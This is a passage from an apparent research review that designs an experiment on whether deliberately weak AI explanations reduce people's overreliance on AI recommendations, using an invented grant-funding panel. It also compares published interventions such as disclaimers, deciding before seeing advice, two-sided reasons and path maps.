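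The largest obstacle is that much of the AI's influence doesn't depend on its reasons, as the MIT Solve experiment showed. People who learned only to disregard bad arguments would still give the recommendation its usual weight. To rely on it less, they would have to treat a bad argument as a reason to doubt the recommendation. Some of that doubt is sensible, since an adviser with a good case would normally make it. But a chatbot can give a poor explanation for a defensible choice, so people who have learned to reject the choice along with the explanation will sometimes be wrong.

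## Designing a test of exposure to weak explanations

A study of the funding panel could directly test whether weak explanations change how people treat later advice. Participants would choose between pairs of invented projects. For the first six decisions, everyone would see the AI's recommendation, but one group would get strong reasons for it, another weak reasons and the third no reasons. All three groups would then make eight more decisions with the same mix of strong and weak explanations, and the researcher would compare how closely each group followed the AI. Participants would return two weeks later to make another eight decisions.

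### Choosing the decisions

The study needs 22 pairs of projects, each with two half-page applications. Invented applications are better than real ones because no one can then lose a grant through poor advice.

To find pairs with two defensible options, the researcher can have about 60 people choose a project from each pair without AI and say whether a reasonable panel member could choose the other one. A pair stays in if each project gets between 35% and 65% of the votes and most people accept the other choice as reasonable. A pair that splits the wider population evenly will rarely fall outside that range by chance. The second answer helps exclude pairs that split people into two groups so sure of their choices that the AI could hardly change their minds.

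Each participant should get the pairs in a random order, so that no group has easier decisions in the measured block. Eight decisions is manageable for that block, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also used eight dilemmas.

### Writing the explanations

In the judgment-calls trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues had the agent make the best honest case for its lean every time, so they could not compare good reasons with bad ones. Here each pair needs a strong and a weak explanation for both projects, or 88 explanations in total. The strong explanations are cogent and the weak ones are not. Suppose the lunch club's application says it would meet twice a week, and the workshop's says once:

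| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| For the workshop | "Both projects ask for £12,000. The workshop would take 40 people and the lunch club 30, so it is the better choice if you want to reach as many people as possible." | "Both projects ask for £12,000. The workshop's form has 40 answers and the lunch club's has 30, so it is the better choice if you want to reach as many people as possible." |
| For the lunch club | "Both projects ask for £12,000. The lunch club would meet twice a week and the workshop once, so it is the better choice if you want to give people regular company." | "Both projects ask for £12,000. The lunch club's organiser phoned twice and the workshop's once, so it is the better choice if you want to give people regular company." |

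The weak explanations contain true but irrelevant facts. Invented facts would be riskier, because a reader who doesn't check them may find them more convincing than the truth. For example, if a workshop was for 40 people, saying it was for 60 would make it sound better.

These flaws are deliberately crude. If people are no warier after seeing six of them, subtler flaws are unlikely to make them warier. If crude flaws do make people warier, the effect may not extend to polished arguments. The researcher can get some evidence on this by giving half the weak explanations in the second block a less obvious flaw, such as describing the benefits of only one project.

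### Checking that only quality differs

People who take no further part in the study should rate the explanations before anyone else sees them. One panel reads the applications and judges whether the stated facts support the recommendation, given the stated aim. The raters don't have to share that aim. The researcher reports the raters' agreement as kappa and rewrites any explanation that fewer than eight out of ten raters label as the researcher intended.

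The test should check length and tone separately, because people respond to both. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. A second experiment combined three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty, and participants' confidence varied with both.

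The examples above are all about 30 words long. A different panel can rate, from 1 to 7, how confident, warm and fluent each explanation sounds. Strong and weak explanations can be treated as matched on a rating if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between them lies within half a point of zero. This rule is better than relying on the lack of a significant difference, since a small panel could fail to detect a large one.

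### Running the two blocks

The computer randomly assigns each person to see strong, weak or no reasons in the first block. For every decision, it also picks which way the AI leans at random, with equal odds. The group without reasons still gets recommendations, because people may treat advice differently once they are used to it. Nobody gets feedback, because there are no right answers. The AI keeps the same name throughout so that people can apply what they have learned about it.

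In the second block, each participant makes two decisions for each combination of lean (project A or B) and quality (strong or weak). For each group, the researcher calculates one flip rate for strong explanations and another for weak ones. The average of these rates measures reliance, and the difference between them measures discernment.

The main comparison is between people who saw weak reasons in the first block and people who saw strong ones, since only the quality of the reasons differed. If their average flip rates are 0.30 and 0.50, weak reasons may have lowered reliance, or strong reasons may have raised it. If the flip rate is also 0.50 in the group that saw recommendations without reasons, the weak reasons lowered reliance. If that group's rate is 0.30, the strong reasons raised it, and the weak ones had no more effect than bare recommendations.

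### How many people the study needs

With balanced leans, a flip rate of 0.50 means that people choose the AI's option 75% of the time, and a flip rate of 0.30 means 65%. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each person made a single decision, the number of people in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

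Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.65, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 326.

Eight decisions from one person are worth less than eight from different people, because some people follow advice more readily than others. The design effect corrects for this:

design effect = 1 + (decisions per person − 1) × within-person correlation

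With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. Each group needs 326 × 2.4 = 782 decisions, or about 98 people making eight decisions each, for a total of 294 people across the three groups. The correlation is a guess until a pilot provides an estimate. If it is 0.4, each group needs 155 people. At a correlation of 0.2, asking for 16 decisions instead of eight would reduce each group only from 98 to 82 people, which is too small a reduction to justify doubling everyone's work.

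A fall in reliance from 0.50 to 0.30 would also be large. Detecting a smaller fall, to 0.40, takes about 375 people per group. The effect could be this small because people who become more discerning may keep following strong explanations as before, so their average reliance falls by only half as much as their reliance on weak ones.

Discernment is harder to measure than reliance because it is the difference between two uncertain rates, one for strong explanations and one for weak, each based on four decisions instead of eight. If a person's decisions were independent, the study would need four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size. The within-person correlation lowers that number, because a general readiness to follow advice raises both rates and cancels out in the subtraction. The study then needs about 131 people per group, compared with 98 for reliance.

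But that figure applies to a 10-point difference in how often people follow the AI, which is a 0.20 gain in discernment, measured in flip rates. Detecting a gain of 0.10 requires about 522 people per group, and more if people differ in how strongly they respond to quality. A researcher who can recruit only 100 people per group should treat any result on discernment as exploratory.

### How reliance changes during a study

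Long experiments can produce some of the overreliance they measure. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) had 47 people identify occupations from 50 short biographies with an AI's help. They divided the tasks into ten blocks of five, and the AI made one wrong prediction in each block. In three of the four conditions, the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block. People who did all the tasks in one session went from spending about 24 seconds on each biography to about 10.

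Complacency is the obvious cause, but people might also come to trust any AI that seems to work. Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by giving some participants only five tasks at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. This did not clearly help, and those participants complained about the number of sessions. The experiment had 47 people in four conditions, too few to show which cause is right, but it is still a good reason to limit the first sitting of the funding study to 14 decisions. The seven earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues list had 20 to 50 tasks.

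Earlier advice can also affect later decisions for reasons other than fatigue. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who sees an algorithm's risk score for some defendants but not others. In one model, the judge follows the score more readily after seeing it in a larger share of earlier cases. In another, the judge follows it less after seeing it make mistakes. In both models, a score shown for one defendant can change the decision about the next, which violates the usual assumption that cases in an experiment are independent.

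Most researchers have ignored this problem. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They recommend estimating three effects separately:

- The immediate effect is the difference that advice makes when someone receives it for the first time.
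- The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had advice all along and someone who is getting it for the first time now.
- The skilling effect is the difference between someone who has just lost access to advice and someone who never had it.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the total effect of always having advice. Wang and Baiocchi developed the framework for algorithms that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial. They exclude language models but argue that the same concerns apply. The funding study is still close to their setting because the researcher writes every explanation in advance.

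The test could measure habituation with a fourth group that makes the first six decisions without AI. Comparing this group with the one that saw bare recommendations would show whether people change only because they get used to an adviser. A few unaided decisions at the end would test for something like a skilling effect. Nobody can score those decisions as right or wrong, but the researcher can check whether people who have read many arguments about headcount now prefer the larger project.

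Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all these effects at several points in time. Some people always have advice, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. The drawback is that each comparison uses only some of the participants. In simulations where people relied more on the algorithm as they used it, this design needed at least 175 decision makers to be more accurate than randomising each decision. When carry-over was weaker, it needed 833 or even 3,678. Fixed groups suit the funding study better because it has one main question.

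Randomising each decision can also underestimate the effect of constant access to advice. Suppose people who always have advice eventually follow it 20 percentage points more often than they did at first. In a trial that gives advice on a random half of decisions, this habit builds up only half as far, so the trial's estimate of the effect on agreement with the AI is about 10 points too low.

A similar problem affects the second block of the funding study, where everyone sees weak explanations, including the comparison group, which had seen only strong ones. By their eighth decision, people in that group have seen three or four weak explanations, so they have received a little of the treatment. If exposure lowers reliance, the gap between the groups will shrink as the block goes on. The researcher should report the results by each decision's position in the block. The first decision avoids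 this problem, but using it alone would require the full 326 people per group.

### Which way each problem pushes the result

The table gives the most likely direction of each bias. "Overstated" means that exposure seems to lower reliance more than it does, or that people seem more discerning than they are.

| Problem | Fall in reliance after weak explanations | Discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong explanations are longer or sound more confident | Overstated | Overstated |
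| People grow complacent over a long series | Understated | Understated |
| People guess the purpose | Overstated | Overstated |
| Weak explanations in the second block affect later decisions | Understated | Either way |
| A weak explanation makes the project itself look weak | Understated | Overstated, but less so after exposure |

Comparing groups removes much of the bias from complacency, because complacency affects all of them. The bias is worse if the researcher compares the same people before and after exposure, because growing complacency can hide a real fall in reliance. Complacency also makes people skim, and they can't tell good reasons from bad if they don't read them.

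Carry-over from one explanation to the next can raise or lower measured discernment. A strong explanation may look better just after a weak one, which widens the gap between responses to the two. Irritation with the weak one may instead make people reject the strong one too, which narrows the gap. The researcher can check for this by comparing responses to strong explanations that followed a weak one with responses to those that followed another strong one.

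People in the weak group are the most likely to guess the study's purpose. Anyone who reads that a project deserves £12,000 because its form has 40 answers may suspect a test of gullibility and reject the advice in order to pass. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no measurable change in behaviour when experienced online participants learned the hypothesis. But it also notes that earlier research consistently found demand effects when the cues were especially pronounced, as an absurd reason would be.

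Researchers can measure how much this matters by stating one hypothesis to one group of participants and the opposite hypothesis to another, as the World Bank's blog post *more experimenter demand effects* describes. The difference between the groups' results gives a range for the possible bias. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) applied this method to 11 standard tasks and found bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In the funding study, the share of eight decisions on which a person follows the AI would have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. A bias of 0.13 standard deviations would then be about 3 points, nearly a third of the 10-point fall the study aims to detect.

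The last problem in the table arises because people can sensibly infer that a workshop probably has little to recommend it if the best thing an adviser can find to say is that its form has 40 answers. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this kind of reasoning with a game about five hidden sticks. A contestant who could see the sticks showed one to a judge, and earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks' average length was over five inches. A six-inch stick is weak evidence that it is. Of the 723 people who played the judge, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Weak evidence moved these people towards the opposite conclusion, with an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the others stayed at about neutral (50.1).

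In the funding study, participants would be wrong to infer from a weak reason that the project had no better one, because the researcher chose the weak reason at random and a strong one was available. People who make this mistake will follow weak explanations less often and so seem good at judging explanations, even though they have misjudged the project. After six silly explanations, they may stop expecting the AI to give its best reason. They would count a weak reason less against the project, and might follow weak explanations more often. Showing a short list of facts about both projects beside every recommendation should reduce the problem, since participants could see what the AI had left out.

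### Following up and debriefing

The follow-up uses eight new pairs and the same adviser. If a quarter of the participants don't return, each group has to start with 131 people to end with 98. The researcher should also check whether the same share of each group returned, because people who found the AI's reasons ridiculous may be less willing to see more of them.

Participants should eventually learn what was wrong with the weak explanations they saw, and a vague paragraph on the last screen may not be enough. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested such standard debriefs in misinformation experiments. False claims about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with unrelated content. Hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher among people who had received a standard debrief before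 answering. Clayton and colleagues then tried a detailed correction straight after the outcome questions, and required people to tick a box confirming that they had seen false information. This made their beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debrief had no discernible effect.

Some evidence suggests that a good correction lasts. In *Debriefing works*, people believed fake news stories less a week after a detailed debriefing than they had in the original study. Many still remembered events from the stories but mostly no longer believed the events had happened.

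In the funding study, debriefing participants right after the first session would make the follow-up measure the combined effect of the weak explanations and the correction. Waiting two weeks is defensible because the projects are invented and the weak explanations contain no false facts about them. The researchers could not justify that delay if the AI had given people bad advice about their health or savings. The consent form should say that the researchers will explain some details only at the end, and the researchers should email the debrief to anyone who drops out.

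In the debrief, the researchers should show each participant the weak explanations that participant read and point out the flaw in each. They should also explain that they chose the recommendations by coin flip and that neither project was the right answer, so nobody leaves thinking they failed a test. Finally, participants should confirm they understand that the researchers wrote the weak explanations on purpose. Otherwise, participants may think less of real AI systems because of flaws that no real system produced.

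## Other ways to reduce overreliance

Weak explanations would have to prepare people for advice they haven't seen yet, while most other methods act on the current decision by changing what the tool displays or what people gain from checking its advice. For each method, it matters whether it reduces bad reliance without also reducing good reliance, and whether it can work on tasks with no correct answer.

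Many methods fail on the first question because they only make people agree with the AI more often or less often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives an unusually clear example. Between the first and last of its four conditions, every 10-point rise in how often people accepted right advice came with an 8.8-point fall in how often they overrode wrong advice. If people had simply agreed more with everything, the fall would have been 10 points. The change was still worthwhile because the AI was right three times out of four, but on a subjective task nobody can work out whether such a change is worthwhile.

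The second question is harder to answer from experiments. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies have mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. For a funding panel, good reliance has to mean something else, such as following advice supported by cogent reasons and accurate facts.

### Explanations that are cheaper to check than the task

By 2023, several experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought this was because checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check an AI's explanation of its answer about a passage, people have to read the passage, and by then they could have answered the question themselves.

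They theorize that people weigh effort against accuracy, though not always consciously. Agreeing with the AI takes no effort but is sometimes a mistake. People can catch those mistakes by doing the task alone or checking the AI's work, but both take effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. In the fourth experiment (114 people), overreliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose. In the fifth (76 people), people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy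 to understand or that came with hard mazes.

Mazes suit this theory because a drawn route is easy to trace. On many other hard decisions, the explanation is also hard to follow, and it helps less. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering college entrance exam, which were too difficult for most of them to solve. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised these figures to 74.0% and 58.0%, so it helped people recognise right answers but did not reduce overreliance.

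In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported a more dramatic failure, though the finding has since become less certain. They gave people ten visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. The AI was wrong on four. When it was wrong, participants who saw a written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

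An early version of the paper said that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors, and reported p < .001 for the differences between conditions. The revised text gives p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold. The early version gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for error recovery and overall accuracy, so one may have been copied from the other. With 20 people in each condition and four wrong answers per person, the two recovery rates amount to 13 out of 80 and 30 out of 80. The gap is suggestive, but a larger experiment is needed to test it. However, people who saw probabilities agreed with right answers less often (75.8% of the time) than people who saw explanations (84.2%).

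Cohen and colleagues found the reverse on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Compared with showing the answer alone, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. The cost-benefit theory could plausibly explain this, since it is easier to compare a written argument with a written question than with a pattern of shapes. But these groups also had only 20 people each.

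A tool for the funding panel could make some facts easy to check by showing the two projects' costs and locations side by side, with links to the relevant lines in each application, but it could not make the choice itself checkable. The theory also suggests that the panel member would have little reason to use the links. If both projects are good, checking is unlikely to save her from a mistake, so it is sensible to save effort by agreeing with the AI. This may partly explain why analysts deferred so much in the judgment-calls trial.

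### Deciding first, or waiting

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. For instance, a tool can ask for the person's own answer first or delay the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where participants judged photographs of meals. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people accepted wrong advice less often, but also right advice. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Is That Clear?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from this line of work. This dislike and distrust make it harder to persuade people to use such tools.

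*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the timing of advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so on 27% of the face pairs. They followed the advice more when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. They also missed correct advice when they didn't ask for it, and overall accuracy did not change. In the second, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. Those who asked tended to doubt the answer already, and they followed it less, even when it was right.

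The third experiment comes closest to a solution. Its 86 participants decided alone and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Kokje and colleagues compared this with showing the answer from the start. Scaled to 1,000 pairs, the results were:

| | AI's answer shown from the start | Shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejects right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Person sees wrong advice and accepts it | 21 | 9 |
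| Person makes the AI's mistake alone and sees no advice | – | 19 |
| Total errors | 77 | 68 |

The drop from 21 to 9 isn't a fair measure of the reduction in overreliance. Some of the 21 people would have made the AI's mistake without any advice, and in the other condition those people are counted in the row below. Counting both rows, the final answer matched the AI's mistake 28 times when people decided first, against 21 when they saw the AI's answer immediately. When someone has already made the same mistake as the AI, its advice gives them no reason to check their answer again.

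The published percentages also show that people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its advice 59% of the time when it was right but only 16% of the time when it was wrong, so they were clearly not just following or ignoring it. Nobody can say whether deciding first made them better at telling good advice from bad, because people who saw the AI's answer from the start gave no first answer to compare.

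The panel member could write down her choice and a reason for it before she sees the AI's recommendation. This method needs no answer key, but it offers only partial protection. In the judgment-calls trial, analysts who had already taken a side still often switched when the agent disagreed. And if she does keep her first choice, she hasn't necessarily judged better, since she may have chosen hastily.

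*Adjust for Trust* made people pause when their trust in the AI was unusually high or low. The pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance, possibly because a pause gives people time to find a flaw but no new reason to accept advice they already doubt.

### Warnings, highlighted doubts and withheld answers

Chatbots already display warnings that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a disclaimer with two more elaborate methods. One highlighted the words in the answer where the language model's uncertainty was highest. The other withheld the answer and gave people guidance for working it out themselves.

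Each of the 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the contents of two jars, which held 403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans. They answered alone, saw advice of random quality, and answered again. They could earn up to a fifth of their pay as a bonus for accuracy.

The methods reduced overreliance, but mostly by reducing all reliance. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. There were just two of those questions, so the improvement might not extend to others. Highlighting had the smallest effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. Withholding the answer made people better at keeping their own right answers in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. Participants' confidence was a poor guide throughout, since it tended to rise more after they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the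 AI.

Highlighting looks like the least useful of the three for the funding panel. It marks uncertainty about individual words, and a model can assign a high probability to the word "workshop" even when there is no good reason to prefer the workshop. A disclaimer to verify the advice is reasonable for the attendance figures, but it gives the panel member nothing to do about the value judgment.

Withholding the recommendation is more promising on subjective tasks than the average result suggests. In the MIT Solve experiment, the AI's recommendation alone had more influence than its reasons. A tool that presented only the facts about each project would remove that influence. The panel would lose little, because when both projects deserve funding, there is no single right recommendation. The tool could still favour one project through its choice of facts.

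### Reasons against the advice

A less drastic option is to keep the recommendation but add the case against it. Palod and colleagues tested this in their experiment with the exam problems. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
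| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full text of the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw both sides or the summary than when they saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues say this happened only with both sides, but their own figures also show it for the summary, by smaller margins. By the last column, people who saw the full reasoning were just as discerning as those who saw both sides, though people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides. That advantage is uncertain, because the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% represents about seven judgments out of roughly 100, and Palod and colleagues report no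 test of whether it could be chance.

*Adjust for Trust* gives people either reasons for the AI's advice or reasons against it, depending on how much they trust the AI. Each participant worked through 30 problems. Members of the public, in groups of 30, answered science questions, and doctors, in groups of 20, diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

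The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. The tool therefore showed arguments against its own advice when trust was high and arguments for it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, by up to 38%. That was the best result among several settings, so a new user should expect a smaller reduction.

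The method would be hard to transfer to the funding panel, because participants' trust rose and fell as they learned how often the AI had been right, and a panel gets no such feedback. Without a record of right and wrong advice, it is unclear how much trust would be too much. Panel members would also have to keep rating their trust, because attempts to infer trust from people's behaviour did not work well enough.

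Two-sided explanations have neither problem, and they let people see the case for both options before choosing. The panel member could read that the workshop takes more people for the money, and that the lunch club's members may have nobody else to eat with. She would then have to decide which matters more. Reading both cases takes longer, though, and the AI still writes them. If it writes a fluent case for the workshop and a clumsy one for the lunch club, the explanation will look balanced but still favor the workshop. Two equally polished cases can also mislead when one project is much better.

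### Evidence the user can inspect

People rarely follow links to an AI's sources, but Kim and colleagues found that links could help even when few participants opened them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. They saw an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open two evidence documents with a click on the same screen.

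Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, a much wider gap than in most of the experiments here.

Every participant had access to the evidence, so the study can't show whether the evidence made them cautious. Warren and colleagues varied only the explanations, which made no significant difference to reliance. They had also changed the task after a pilot in which people read the documents and ignored the AI. Participants now chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, rather than calling each claim true or false. Choosing more research is easy when a claim is doubtful, so some of the caution may come from the wording of the choice.

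Among people who saw no real explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of those who saw the two kinds of written explanation. This matters for design because people seem to treat a written explanation as a substitute for the documents. Some also took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

On a subjective task, evidence the panel member can inspect would let them catch an invented attendance figure in seconds, but it can support only the factual premises. A tool that gives evidence for every figure but leaves the value premise unstated might make the whole argument look better supported than it is.

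### Paying people to be right

If people defer because checking isn't worth the effort, rewarding accuracy should reduce overreliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this with an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them.

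In the fourth experiment (843 people), some participants had money at stake and saw a reminder of this before every question. Those who could consult the AI did so for 4.53 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.27 without the incentive. They also answered more questions correctly (16% instead of 11%) and declined to answer more often (8% instead of 2%).

These improvements are real but small. People with the same incentive but no AI answered 27% correctly and declined 41% of the time. The stakes were also small. In the third experiment, for which Marcoccia and colleagues state the amounts, people gained or lost 10 cents per answer. The maze experiments suggest that larger rewards would reduce overreliance more.

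The advice was nearly always wrong, so anything that made people consult the AI less would have improved their accuracy. The experiments can't show whether people who stand to lose money also reject good advice. The last experiment rules out one simple remedy, leaving people free to ignore advice they didn't request. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people without an incentive got only 7% of the questions right, and those with one got 14%.

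An employer can't pay a panel member for choosing the right project when there is no right project, but it could give the decision real consequences. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) did this with 450 people, who decided how to split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. A third of them discussed it with ChatGPT, a third with another person, and a third with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people split the money. But everyone had the same stakes, so the stakes may not be why the advice had no effect, and people may simply know how generous they want to be.

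Asking people to justify their decisions is another substitute for payment, but it is less effective than it sounds. In the judgment-calls trial, most analysts repeated the agent's talking points when they explained their choices, so a panel that required written reasons might just receive the AI's reasons.

### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

AI agents make many decisions that nobody asked them to make. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a correct price but assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website but still has to pay a surcharge at the door, because she didn't know the agent had made that assumption.

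A path map shows the choices the agent made and what would have happened if it had chosen differently. To test the idea, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 48 people for their view on a question that data could inform, showed them AI-generated analyses, and then asked for their view again. In one condition participants saw a single defensible analysis with an extreme result, and in others they saw several analyses that made different choices.

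People who saw several analyses gave less weight to the extreme result, and their final views were closer to the median of all the defensible results. They also found the task more mentally demanding. Seeing nine analyses helped little more than seeing three. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely proposed a different analytical choice, so most of them probably would not have thought of the alternatives themselves.

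Unlike most of the other methods, this one was tested on a question with no correct answer. The researchers measured overreliance by how much an extreme result shifted people's views. That is a reasonable standard, but the median depends on which analyses the display includes. An agent that offered three alternatives with similar assumptions could steer people just as effectively as one that showed a single analysis. The test also favoured the method, because the single analysis was always extreme. If an agent's first result were typical, showing alternatives would change people's views much less.

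For the funding panel, the display could be very short. Suppose the lunch club would meet twice a week and the workshop once. The workshop would have more places, 40 to 30, but the lunch club would have more weekly visits, 60 to 40. If the AI's recommendation came with both comparisons, the panel member would see that it depended on whether to count places or visits, and that she could make this choice herself.

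A user who is shown a choice might still let the AI make it. *Atlas* (2026) describes researchers who used agents for long projects, one of whom said the agent settled hidden choices as "a matter of taste". All the participants said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. When the tool displayed choices with reasons, one participant reported following its top recommendation about 80% of the time. Ranking the alternatives steers users back toward the AI's preference, which the display was supposed to expose, so a tool for a funding panel would do better to list them in random order.

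### The methods compared

In the table, bad reliance means following wrong advice or, for path maps, being pulled towards an extreme result. Bo and colleagues found that people took longer when answers were withheld. The other time entries are estimates based on how each method works.

| Method | Bad reliance | Good reliance | Cost in time | Needs a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that are cheap to check (Vasconcelos and colleagues; Cohen and colleagues) | Lower on hard mazes and LSAT questions | Higher on LSAT questions | Low, if checking really is easy | Yes for the advice, no for its factual premises |
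| Probabilities instead of explanations (Cohen and colleagues) | Possibly lower on visual puzzles (p = .055 across conditions) | Slightly lower on visual puzzles | Low | Yes |
| Forced waiting or thinking (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) | Lower | Lower | The length of the wait | No |
| Deciding first, with advice only after disagreement (Kokje and colleagues) | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but more of the AI's mistakes in the final answers | Slightly higher | A second decision after each disagreement | No |
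| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Lower | Mostly lower, with a better balance on LSAT questions | Almost none | No, but it helps only with facts |
| Highlighted uncertainty (Bo and colleagues) | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Low | No, but it says little about values |
| Withheld answer (Bo and colleagues) | Lower | Mostly lower | High | No |
| Reasons matched to trust (*Adjust for Trust*) | Lower | Higher | Extra reading and a trust rating each time | Yes, for the feedback that trust depends on |
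| Reasons for and against (Palod and colleagues) | 46.9%, against 54.2% with the answer alone | 67.7%, against 60.4% | About twice the reading | No |
| Evidence on the same screen (Warren and colleagues) | 35.7%, with no comparison group | 73.4%, with no comparison group | Moderate | No, but it helps only with facts |
| Payment for accuracy (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Lower | Untested | More effort per decision | Yes |
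| Path maps (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Lower | Untested | Moderate, with more mental effort | No |
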